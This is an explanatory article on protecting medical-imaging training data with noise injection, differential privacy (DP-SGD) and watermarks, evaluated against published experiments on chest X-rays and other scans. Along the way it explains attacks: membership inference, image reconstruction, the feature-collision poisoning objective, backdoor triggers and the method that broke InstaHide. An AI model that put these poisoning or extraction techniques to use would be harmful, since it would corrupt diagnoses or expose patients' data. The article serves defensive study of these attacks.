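# Noise injection and digital watermarking of training data as defences against privacy leakage and data poisoning

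## The threats to training data and the two defences

Noise injection and digital watermarking are two ways to protect the data used to train machine-learning models. Noise injection adds random numbers to the data, the training process or the finished model, so that nobody can work back from the model to an individual record. A digital watermark is a hidden pattern in a file that a program can later use to check where the file came from or whether someone has changed it. Both matter in medical imaging because scans are sensitive personal information and a model trained on altered scans can misread a patient's disease.

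Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (2026) reports that Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, recommended both defences at the European Congress of Radiology (ECR) in Vienna in March 2026. He suggested an extra layer of noise to mask the original training data, and watermarks to make data integrity easier to verify and to help against data poisoning. He added that such measures cost money and increase latency, the delay between acquiring an image and having a usable result. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026), a news account of the session of 4 March, reports that he recommended noise and tools that compare a model's output with its training data. It applies his remark about cost to those two measures and does not mention watermarks.

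Neither account gives measurements, but the advice contains three claims that experiments can test: that noise hides individuals, that watermarks protect against tampering and poisoning, and that both add noticeable cost and delay.

### From the scanner to the deployed model

A CT scanner saves a chest scan as a DICOM file, the standard format in radiology, which combines the pixels with a header containing the patient's name, the date and details of the machine. The hospital stores the file in its picture archiving and communication system (PACS). A research team later copies it, strips the identifiers, attaches a label such as "nodule" and adds it to a dataset. A training program adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels. The hospital or a vendor then deploys the model, and clinicians send it new scans.

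The archive is the first place where the scan can leak or change. In 2021 attackers got into the Irish health service through one phishing email, spread unnoticed for several weeks and then encrypted every connected system. Cuocolo warned that an attacker could instead corrupt a small percentage of a hospital's files, leaving staff unable to tell which are genuine. An attacker may not need to break in. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators among the people whose ordinary jobs let them insert or change training records. Its attack scenarios are hypothetical but based on published experiments.

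Copying the scan into a dataset creates another target. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) describes the growth of medical data lakes, which hold large amounts of data from several hospitals, and the damage that a leak from one would do. De-identification only partly protects patients. US health privacy law requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, and *Real-World Imaging Data* (2026) points out that a research team has to look for them in the written report, the pixels and the DICOM header. The patient's anatomy is still visible after they are removed. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (2022) compares a chest X-ray to a fingerprint, because a neural network can match it to other X-rays of the same person in a public dataset and so link that person to the accompanying metadata. The attacker must already hold an image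 of a known patient, for example from a stolen CD.

During training, data may leak even if the scans stay in the hospital. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model by sending model updates, instead of scans, to a server. The Radiological Society of North America's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks* reports that attackers can use those updates to infer or reconstruct the underlying data. An attacker who controls a hospital can also send malicious updates that corrupt the shared model directly.

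Once the model is in use, it can expose its training data. Cuocolo argued that a deployed model is easier to reach than the archive that holds the data.

### How a model leaks its training data

Membership inference is an attack that works out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if the training data came from a study of people with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

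The simplest attack works because training reduces the model's loss on the records in the training set. The loss measures how far the model's prediction lies from the correct label. An attacker who holds a patient's scan computes the model's loss on it and guesses that the scan was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), credits this method to Yeom and colleagues, who used the average loss on training examples as the threshold. Shokri and colleagues devised an attack that requires more computation. The attacker uses their own data to train many "shadow" models, measures how confident each one is on records inside and outside its training set, and trains a classifier to tell the two patterns apart. Vassilev and colleagues report that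 the two attacks are about equally precise when the attacker must keep false positives rare.

Small datasets make membership inference easier. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise their data heavily. It cites a result by Yeom and colleagues that links the attacker's advantage to the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. It also warns that the standard shadow-model test underestimates leakage, so a hospital that runs only that test may think its model leaks less than it does.

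Generative models need a different test because they produce images instead of diagnoses. For diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise, an attacker can check how accurately the model reconstructs a given scan and treat a low error as a sign that the scan was in the training data. But some scans are easy to reconstruct whether or not the model has seen them. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) corrects for how hard each scan is to reconstruct and compares only certain spatial frequencies, which are roughly scales of detail. Its attack outperformed earlier ones on several medical image datasets.

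A reconstruction attack recovers a training record, or a close likeness of it, from a model or its updates. How much it recovers depends heavily on what the attacker knows and can access. The model inversion attack of Fredrikson and colleagues recovers an image typical of a class, which resembles the training images but isn't one of them. Balle and colleagues recovered an actual training sample, but they assumed that the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. Haim and colleagues worked from the parameters of a two-class neural network.

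An attacker may be able to extract patient data from a generative model just by prompting it. Cuocolo gave the example of requesting a brain MRI of a 40-year-old man with glioblastoma from a named hospital. If the model has overfitted, the output may be recognisable as a real patient. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (2025) traces such copying to duplicate images or captions in the training set, which a data manager can easily fix before adding any noise.

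### How altered data corrupt a model

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The main kinds are these:

- **General degradation.** The attacker lowers accuracy across the board: a pneumonia detector makes more mistakes on every sort of patient.
- **Targeted error.** The attacker changes the result for a few chosen cases or for one group: a lung model misses early cancers mainly in one part of the population.
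- **Backdoor.** The attacker plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger: an X-ray with a small bright square in one corner comes back as normal, whatever disease is visible.
- **Wrong labels.** The attacker leaves the pixels alone and changes the diagnosis: scans with fractures enter the dataset as healthy.

Changing labels is a method more than an aim, and it can serve any of the other purposes. An attacker who cannot touch the labels has a harder task, but a feasible one. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, set out a "feature collision" attack by Shafahi and colleagues. The attacker picks a scan $x_t$ that the model should misread, takes an ordinary image $x_b$ from the class the attacker wants it to land in, and searches for a poisoned image $x$ that minimises

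$$\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - x_b\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the poisoned image's features close to the target's. The second keeps the poisoned image looking like the ordinary image to a person. A radiologist who checks the label sees a healthy lung labelled "healthy", while the model learns to treat the region around $x_t$ as healthy. Goldblum and colleagues also report that such attacks were brittle in benchmark tests when the attacker did not know the victim's network and training settings.

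Ordinary performance tests usually reveal general degradation but usually miss backdoors. Cuocolo described a model that works for 99% of cases but adds or hides a tumour when a particular scanner tag or noise pattern appears. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later get it into the patient's scan. Abtahi and colleagues put the number of poisoned samples needed in the hundreds. Because the hospital cannot cut the bad records out of a trained model, it has to retrain from scratch and validate again.

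### Where noise can go

The earliest way to inject noise is by adding random values to the pixels of the images before training. A thief who later steals the scans gets only the noisy versions, but so does the training program, which may need the detail that the noise hides.

A developer can instead add noise to the training updates. The usual method is DP-SGD, which limits each record's effect on every update and adds random noise to the total. The stored scans are unchanged, and the protection applies to the model.

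The last option is to train the model as usual, then add noise to its parameters or to its outputs, such as confidence scores. Adding noise to the outputs protects only against attackers who have to use the query interface, since anyone with a copy of the parameters can compute the exact scores. Adding noise to the parameters avoids that weakness, but the developer has to know how much one record could have changed the parameters, which is hard to determine for a deep neural network.

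Cuocolo's wording in both accounts suggests adding noise to the dataset. But DP-SGD, which Vassilev and colleagues name as the most widely used training method with a formal privacy guarantee, adds noise to the model's updates during training. Good results for noisy updates are therefore weak evidence for his advice as worded.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that a procedure's output is almost equally likely with or without any one record. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as a training program with noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. In the form that *Power Mechanism* (2025) gives, $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

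$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Epsilon limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. Suppose $\delta$ is zero (pure DP) and an attacker starts out 50% sure that a patient is in the dataset. After seeing the model, the attacker can be at most 52% sure if epsilon is 0.1 and at most 73% sure if epsilon is 1. If epsilon is 5, the limit is above 99%, so the guarantee rules out little.

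Delta is a small allowance for failure. A procedure that published each scan in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 scans and a delta of 1 in 10,000, it would expose one patient's scan on average. Developers therefore set delta well below one divided by the number of records. Epsilon and delta together form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection.

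The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. If a hospital publishes the number of scans that show pneumonia, adding one scan changes the count by at most 1, so random noise with a typical size of $1/\epsilon$ is enough for the privacy guarantee. Noise added to an image by eye, without calculating the sensitivity, may make the patient harder to recognise but does not provide this guarantee.

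The guarantee still holds after any later processing of the output, and by definition it covers membership inference and reconstruction. It does not cover theft of the model itself, and Vassilev and colleagues cite negative results on its use against attacks that infer general properties of a training set. They also note that developers often choose large epsilons to preserve accuracy. The 2020 US Census release used 19.61, which in theory lets one record multiply the probability of an output by about 330 million. Real leakage may be far lower, because the guarantee bounds the worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers measure leakage by attacking their own models.

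The definition protects one record at a time. For several records there is a rule called group privacy. Suppose two datasets differ in $k$ records. One can get from the first to the second in $k$ steps, changing one record at each step, and each step multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\epsilon}$. For pure DP the whole path therefore gives, as *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) states it,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

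So $k$ records together are protected only at $k$ times epsilon. If delta is above zero, it grows too, and *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) gives the multiplier as $(e^{k\epsilon}-1)/(e^{\epsilon}-1)$. With an epsilon of 1 and ten records, delta is multiplied by almost 13,000.

If a developer counts each X-ray as a separate record and promises an epsilon of 1, a patient with ten X-rays in the dataset is protected only at an epsilon of 10. Papers also vary in how they measure the difference between two datasets. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) counts adding or removing a record as one step, so replacing a record takes two. Epsilons from different papers are comparable only if the papers count both records and steps in the same way.

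Group privacy also explains why a privacy tool might resist poisoning. Suppose training on clean data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that misses a certain tumour. With pure DP at an epsilon of 1, adding one poisoned scan can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and adding five can raise it to at most about 15%. At seven scans the bound passes 100% and no longer limits the attacker. At an epsilon of 0.1, it takes about 70 scans to reach that point. These are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall well short of them. However, Goldblum and colleagues describe how an attacker can manipulate data before the noise is added, and the noise then helps hide the manipulation from the server.

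### Fragile, robust and dataset watermarks

A fragile watermark is a hidden mark designed to break when an image is altered, to reveal tampering. For example, a program might compute a short code from a scan and hide it in the lowest-order bits of the pixels, where the eye cannot see it. If someone later paints out a nodule, the code no longer matches the scan. A digital signature, which is a cryptographic code stored with the file, can also reveal tampering, and it leaves the pixels unchanged.

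A robust watermark, by contrast, is designed to survive copying, compression and editing, so that an owner can show where an image came from. It is a poor test of integrity because a forger could add a tumour to the image and leave the mark readable.

A dataset watermark is a mark placed in training data to make models trained on that data recognisable. The owner alters some of the training scans to change how a model trained on them responds to certain inputs, then tests a suspect model for that response. A backdoor works in much the same way, but an attacker plants it to make the model produce wrong outputs.

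In Behrends's account, Cuocolo did not specify a type of watermark. Fragile watermarks are the type suited to verifying integrity, so evidence about the other two types has little bearing on that part of his advice.

### Who the attacker is

An outsider who can only query the deployed model threatens privacy through membership inference and reconstruction. Adding noise during training or to the outputs directly addresses these attacks. Watermarks do not prevent them, since the outsider never handles the training files.

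A contributor is a legitimate supplier of data, such as a partner hospital in a shared project. If a contributor alters a scan or its label before anyone applies a watermark, the altered version will pass the watermark check, because the check detects only changes made after marking. Differentially private training does little to limit a contributor's influence unless they send few records.

An insider with access to the archive can change scans after they are marked. A fragile watermark is useful against this unless the insider also has the watermarking key and can mark the altered scans again. Once inside the network, the outside attacker in the Irish case would have been in much the same position as a member of staff.

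A thief who copies the dataset has the scans and does not need to query a model. Noise added to the training updates gives no protection, because the stored files contain no noise. Noise added to the images may help if it is strong enough to prevent re-identification but weak enough to preserve the scans' diagnostic value. A dataset watermark helps only if the thief later trains a model on the scans and the owner can test that model.

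## Noise added to the images themselves

Cuocolo's advice, taken literally, means altering the scans before training a model on them. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed such a scheme in *InstaHide*, for hospitals that want to train a shared model without showing each other their patients' images. Another group broke it the same year.

### How InstaHide works

InstaHide hides each private image in a mixture of several images and then scrambles the signs of the pixels. In its strongest published version, each mixture contains six images:

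1. The program takes a private image and picks one other private image at random, plus four images from a large public collection such as ImageNet.
2. It gives each of the six a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and adds the weighted images together pixel by pixel. It mixes the labels of the two private images using the same weights.
3. It tosses a coin for each pixel of the mixture and reverses the pixel's sign if the coin lands heads. Negative values are normal here because the program first shifts every image so that its pixels average zero.
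4. It repeats all this with new random choices each time the training program passes through the dataset. The network sees only the results.

Suppose a pixel is 0.8 in the first private image, which has a weight of 0.3, and −0.4 in the second, which has a weight of 0.2. The public images average −0.6 at that pixel and have a combined weight of 0.5. The mixture is then 0.24 − 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.14, and the program stores either −0.14 or 0.14, depending on the coin flip.

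A network can still learn from these images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Huang and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 89.8% with six-image mixtures. Mixing lengthened training by less than 5%. They cite 72% accuracy for DP-SGD on the same benchmark. They also warned that CT and MRI scans, which have uniform backgrounds and similar structures, hide each other poorly, so a hospital should mix its scans with varied public images.

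They based their case for security on the amount of work an attacker would have to do. With ten million public images and four images in each mixture, there are about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to choose the two public ones. Guessing the signs of several thousand pixels would take even longer. But these figures are for trial and error, and the paper did not prove that an attacker had no faster method. To encourage attempts, the team published a challenge consisting of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones.

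### How the attack recovered the images

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020), Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered close likenesses of all 100 private images in under an hour. They used a separate weakness in InstaHide's random-number generator to obtain the true images for comparison.

Their attack began by taking the absolute value of every pixel. In the example above, −0.14 and 0.14 both become 0.14, so the coin tosses no longer matter. The attacker loses the original sign of the mixture but doesn't need to guess the mask. Huang and colleagues had noted that flipping signs at random amounts to keeping only absolute values.

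Carlini and colleagues next had to find out which encodings contained the same private image. They made their own encodings from public photographs and trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings shared a source image. It was right 91% of the time on new pairs. A second network, which compared an encoding with four others that probably shared a source image, reached 96%. They used the networks' scores to sort the 5,000 encodings into 100 overlapping groups, one for each private image, with each encoding in two groups.

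InstaHide mixes labels and images in the same proportions, so the attackers could read most of the mixing weights from the labels. Each encoding then gave an equation in which the weighted sum of two unknown private images equalled a known result, plus some interference from the public images. Every private image appeared in about 100 encodings, and the interference differed each time, so it largely averaged out. A standard optimisation method found the images that best fitted all the equations.

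Mixing in more public images doesn't help, because the sum of many unrelated images behaves more like the plain random noise that the reconstruction method assumes. Carlini and colleagues found that their reconstructions improved as more public images were added.

Publishing only one encoding of each image offers more protection, but not enough. Carlini and colleagues tested this on mixtures of one private and three public images. They trained a generative network to restore the missing signs, then searched the public collection for the images in each mixture. In 69% of cases they identified all three, and subtracting them left a nearly perfect copy of the private image. The attack requires the public collection that the hospital used.

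In a later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues accepted that the recoveries were accurate but questioned whether the attack would work in practice. Its running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, so it is far harder to run on 100,000 images than on 100. They also called publishing the encodings the most vulnerable use of InstaHide. In federated learning, an attacker sees only model updates and would first have to recover the encodings from those. That is a fair defence of InstaHide in federated learning, but it does not help a hospital that wants altered scans to be safe if someone steals them, because the thief then has the encodings.

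### Why a useful encoding gives information away

Carlini and colleagues also proved limits on any scheme of this type. Suppose a hospital encodes its scans so that others can train models on them for many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart is enlarged, a rib is broken or the patient has a pacemaker. An attacker can train those models too. Given one encoded scan and two candidate originals, the attacker runs every model on the encoding and picks the candidate that better fits the answers. The more accurate the models are on encoded scans, the more often this works.

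The proof concerns telling two images apart, which is easier than reconstructing one, so it does not show that every encoding is as weak as InstaHide. It also does not rule out an encoding designed for a single task. For example, a program that replaced each scan with its correct diagnosis would reveal nothing else about the patient and be fully useful for that diagnosis, but anyone with such a program would not need to train a model.

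The unavoidable leak from a whole dataset can be very small. Carlini and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well two datasets that differ in one record can be told apart. The bound is roughly one divided by three times the number of records, which for 10,000 scans is about 0.003 percentage points better than a coin toss. Differential privacy allows such small leaks but limits their size. InstaHide had no such limit, so its safety depended on nobody finding a better attack.

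### What a guarantee on released images would take

Local differential privacy is the form of differential privacy that suits released images. It applies the guarantee to each record separately, before the record leaves its owner, so the owner need not trust whoever collects the data. The standard example is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Each person tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. If the question is whether they smoke, a smoker says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-smoker with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single answer is weak evidence of whether that person smokes, but the survey team can estimate the share of smokers if enough people reply.

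An X-ray contains far more information than one yes-or-no answer. The usual way to protect a list of numbers is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds a separate random value from a bell curve to each number. For an epsilon below 1, a sufficient standard deviation for the noise is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity. Here the sensitivity is the greatest possible distance between two images, because local differential privacy has to make any image hard to tell from any other.

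Take a greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The two images furthest apart are all black and all white. They differ by 1 at each of 50,176 pixels, so the distance between them is the square root of 50,176, which is 224. Let epsilon be 0.5 and delta 0.00001. The square root in the formula is then about 4.84, and

$$\sigma = \frac{224 \times 4.84}{0.5} \approx 2{,}170.$$

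The noise on each pixel is therefore about 2,170 times the full range from black to white. Even averaging all the pixels leaves an error of about 9.7 times that range, so nobody could reliably tell whether the original was a chest X-ray or a blank sheet.

In principle, a researcher could still learn from a large enough collection, as in the smoking survey. They would need about 940,000 X-rays to estimate the average brightness to within 1% of the range, and about 47 billion to estimate the average value at one pixel equally well. Finding a nodule is much harder than making either estimate.

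Shrinking the images reduces the noise, but not enough to make them usable. At 16 × 16 pixels, the sensitivity falls to 16 and the noise to about 155 times the brightness range, and an image that small is too coarse to show most disease. DP-SGD needs much less noise because it adds it to a total over many records instead of to each image separately.

### Why milder noise does not hide a patient

A hospital could give up the formal privacy guarantee and add little enough noise that a radiologist can still read the image. For example, noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range leaves a chest X-ray grainy but recognisable. With the same delta, an exact calculation for this noise gives an epsilon of about 2.5 million, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

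A program can also remove much of the noise. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray usually have similar values but unrelated noise, so averaging each pixel over a 5 × 5 block cuts the noise to a fifth and blurs the picture only slightly. A trained denoiser does better because it has learned what ribs, lungs and hearts normally look like. Doctors rely on the same regularities to read a grainy scan, so noise that leaves the anatomy clear enough for diagnosis tends to leave it clear enough for an attacker to match the scan to a patient. The noise in the 2,170 calculation does not have this weakness, because its guarantee still holds after any later processing, including denoising.

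If the hospital stores several copies of a scan, each with fresh noise, a thief can average them to reduce the noise. Averaging fifty copies reduces it to about a seventh of the level in a single copy.

Strong noise can also ruin accuracy when it provides no privacy guarantee. Huang and colleagues compared InstaHide with ordinary random noise on CIFAR-10 images. As they increased the noise, accuracy fell from about 94% to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. At the strongest setting, the noise was about nine times as strong as what remained of the image, still far below the level in the X-ray calculation.

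A later variant, DP-InstaHide, adds random noise to mixed images as a defence against poisoning.

### Noise added to finished models

Some early medical work added noise to a trained model rather than to the images. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on mammograms in *Evaluation of Inference Attack Models for Deep Learning on Medical Data*. In their scenario, Hospital A runs the early layers of a neural network on a patient's scan and sends the intermediate result to Hospital B, which runs the remaining layers and returns a diagnosis. An attacker intercepts the intermediate result and tries to rebuild the scan from it.

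The attacker can query Hospital A's part of the network but cannot see its parameters. They submit their own mammograms, record the outputs, and train a second network to turn those outputs back into images. This worked well when there was no defence. Even when Hospital A ran six convolutional layers before sending anything, details inside the breast remained visible in the recovered image.

As a defence, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the trained model's parameters. They used two public mammogram collections, MIAS and CBIS-DDSM, and split the network after the fourth convolutional layer. Reconstruction error here is the mean squared difference between the original and recovered pixels, and a similarity of 1 means the two images match perfectly.

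| Dataset | Noise scale | Diagnostic accuracy | Reconstruction error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAS | None | 62% | 55 | 0.994 |
| MIAS | 0.02 | 60% | 1,992 | 0.714 |
| MIAS | 0.05 | 55% | 6,164 | 0.170 |
| CBIS-DDSM | None | 61.8% | 30 | 0.995 |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.02 | 58.2% | 328 | 0.608 |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.05 | 55.3% | 4,239 | 0.523 |

The noise clearly made the reconstructions worse. On a scale of 0 to 255 grey levels, the typical error on MIAS rose from about 7 levels to about 79. Wu and colleagues described the loss of accuracy as slight, but the models were not very accurate even without noise. Of the 772 CBIS-DDSM test images, 419 were benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would score 54.3%, a point below the model with the stronger noise. The MIAS test set had just 50 images, so a single scan changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

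The experiment also provides little evidence about training data, because the attacker was rebuilding scans that patients had sent for diagnosis. Wu and colleagues did not calculate a sensitivity or claim differential privacy, which they considered unsuitable for attacks on a model already in use. Their result is only an early sign that noise in the parameters can disrupt one particular attack.

They also tried adding noise to a model's predictions, using records of heart patients. The attacker knew everything about a patient except one attribute, such as smoking, and used the model's prediction to help guess it. Flipping some predictions at random, a form of randomised response, made the guesses less accurate. But with a yes-or-no diagnosis, flipping 10% of the predictions gives 10% of patients the opposite of the model's answer.

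### Noise that makes images useless for training

A hospital that is willing to let people look at its scans, but not to let a company train a commercial model on them, can publish them as "unlearnable" images. It first adds a faint, calculated pattern to each scan, so that a model trained on the altered scans performs badly on normal ones. This is data poisoning by the data's owner. The pattern does not hide the patient's identity, because the scan looks almost unchanged and anyone who downloads it can still try to identify the person.

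The main technique is error-minimising noise. A model learns most from the images it gets wrong, so the owner looks for a small change $\delta$ to each image $x$ that makes its label $y$ as easy as possible to predict:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \right].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $f_\theta$ is a model with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ limits how visible the change is. The owner alternates between improving the noise and updating the model. A company that later trains on these images gets a very low loss almost at once, because its model learns the link between the pattern and the label and learns little about disease. The model then fails on clean scans, which lack the pattern.

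Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested this on a range of medical datasets in *Securing Biomedical Images from Unauthorized Training with Anti-Learning Perturbation*, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 19.6% on a set of tissue slides and from 80.7% to 17.4% on blood cells. Chest X-rays were much harder to protect. On CheXpert, a large public collection, accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 70.5%, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their protection did not work well there. Stronger noise did not always protect better. On breast images, a limit of 8 levels cut accuracy from 84.6% to 46.2%, but a limit of 16 cut it only to 73.1%.

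Medical images are particularly hard to protect with noise because many of them are mostly empty background. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Medical Unlearnable Examples* that earlier methods waste much of their noise on these blank areas, where a company can remove it by cropping the images. Their method alters only the pixels that most affect the model's loss. They report that it beat earlier methods on several medical datasets and kept working after cropping.

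A company that suspects the images are protected can respond with adversarial training, which changes the training images slightly at each step in whatever way most increases the model's loss. This discourages the model from relying on faint patterns. Liu and colleagues reported that adversarial training weakened their protection and that they had not solved the problem. The protection held in one task, in which the model outlines a region of the image. With ordinary training, protection reduced the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one from 79.8% to zero, and adversarial training with the stronger noise raised it only to 1.2%. The owner cannot withdraw or strengthen the noise once the images are public, so protection that works on the day of release may fail against a training method developed later.

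## Private training on chest X-rays

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) adds noise to training updates. Abadi and colleagues demonstrated it on deep neural networks in 2016. On a large collection of chest X-rays, it lowered diagnostic performance by about 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the strength of the privacy guarantee. The loss can be much greater on small datasets.

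### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training uses small batches of records. For each batch the program computes a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, which shows how the loss would change if that parameter increased. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An unusual scan can have a very large gradient and so leave a clear trace in the model. DP-SGD limits that trace:

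1. The program draws a batch by including each record with a small, fixed probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It measures the length of each gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the length exceeds a limit $C$, the program shrinks the gradient to length $C$ and keeps its direction. This is called clipping.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together.
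5. It adds a random value from a bell curve to each number in the total. The standard deviation is $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters as in ordinary training.
7. It adds the privacy cost of the update to a running total and stops when the budget is spent.

For a batch of $B$ records with gradients $g_i$, the program therefore uses

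$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

Clipping fixes the sensitivity, because adding or removing one record can change the total by at most $C$.

Suppose a model has two parameters, 0.50 and −0.20, and a batch contains three scans. Let $C$ and $\sigma$ both be 1.

| Scan | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
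|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Second | (3, −4) | 5 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Third | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.5, 0.4). If the random values are −0.6 and 0.5, the noisy total is (0.9, 0.9) and the average is (0.3, 0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, the program subtracts 0.03 from each parameter, giving 0.47 and −0.23. Ordinary training would have produced 0.35 and −0.13, and the second scan alone would have reversed the direction in which the second parameter moved.

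In this example the noise is almost as large as the signal. With 300 scans of the same kind, the total would be (150, 40) and the noise would still have a typical size of 1. If the program added the same noise to each of the 300 gradients separately, the noise in the total would be about 17 times as large. Adding noise to the images is even worse, because the developer cannot choose the sensitivity by limiting the size of each gradient, as clipping allows, and must instead allow for the distance of 224 between two images used in the previous section's X-ray calculation.

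The noise is still considerable in a large model because every parameter gets its own random value. In a network with 4.9 million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise added to the sum of 128 clipped gradients has a length of about 2,200 times $C$, while the sum itself has a length of at most 128 times $C$. Each update is therefore mostly noise. Training works because the noise points in a new random direction each time and largely cancels over thousands of updates, while the gradients continue to move the model in roughly the same direction.

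Training on a small dataset uses up the privacy budget faster. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), by Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, uses an accounting method in which the budget used by each update grows with the square of the share of the dataset in the batch and falls with the square of the noise multiplier. A batch of 100 scans is 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000 but 10% of a dataset of 1,000. With the same noise, each update on the smaller dataset therefore uses about 10,000 times as much of the budget, so the developer has to add more noise or stop training earlier.

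### The 2021 results

In *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They knew of no earlier study that reported an epsilon for classifying medical images. They measured the model by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than one without it, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. The AUROC was 96.0% with ordinary training, 88.2% at an epsilon of 2.69 and 84.8% at an epsilon of 0.52.

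A second model, which outlined the liver on CT scans, lost almost no accuracy when trained privately. Its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, was 95.0% without privacy and 94.3% at an epsilon of 0.12. An older method of accounting for privacy loss gives an epsilon of 0.35 for the same training run.

### The study of 193,311 chest radiographs

In the largest of these tests, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) used ordinary hospital data, consisting of 193,311 frontal chest radiographs of 45,016 patients at University Hospital RWTH Aachen. Radiologists had labelled each image for eight findings: an enlarged heart, congestion and, separately for each lung, fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), signs of pneumonia (infiltrates) and collapsed lung tissue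 (atelectasis). The team trained on 153,502 images and tested on the other 39,809, with no patient in both sets.

The network had 4.9 million parameters. The team first trained it without privacy on 210,652 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, and then continued with DP-SGD on the Aachen images. They had to replace batch normalisation, a common component that mixes information across the images in a batch, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record. They also stopped randomly rotating and flipping the training images because these changes, which usually help a model, lowered the accuracy of this one. The clipping limit was 1.5, and training took about 180,000 updates. For each epsilon, the team set the noise level so that the privacy budget ran out on the last update.

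The study repeated the experiment on 1,625 abdominal CT scans from a Munich hospital, 867 of them from patients with pancreatic cancer. Only 975 scans were available for training, and there was no public dataset for pretraining.

| Epsilon | AUROC, chest X-rays | AUROC, pancreas CT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 83.1% | 86.8% |
| 0.54 | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| 1.06 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| 2.04 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| 4.71 | 86.9% | 98.3% |
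| 7.89 (X-rays), 8.0 (CT) | 87.4% | 99.3% |
| No privacy | 89.7% | 99.7% |

On the X-rays, even the loosest privacy budget caused a statistically significant loss. Guessing scores an AUROC of 50%, and private training kept 94% of the non-private model's advantage over guessing at an epsilon of 7.89 and 83% at 0.29. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compare the full scores instead, and so describe the model at 7.89 as reaching 97% of the non-private AUROC. On the CT scans, the loss at an epsilon of 8.0 was too small to distinguish from chance, but the loss under the strictest budget was 13 points, which fits the rule about small datasets. Three other network designs gave similar losses on the X-rays, and a test on 101,354 photographs of the retina showed the same pattern.

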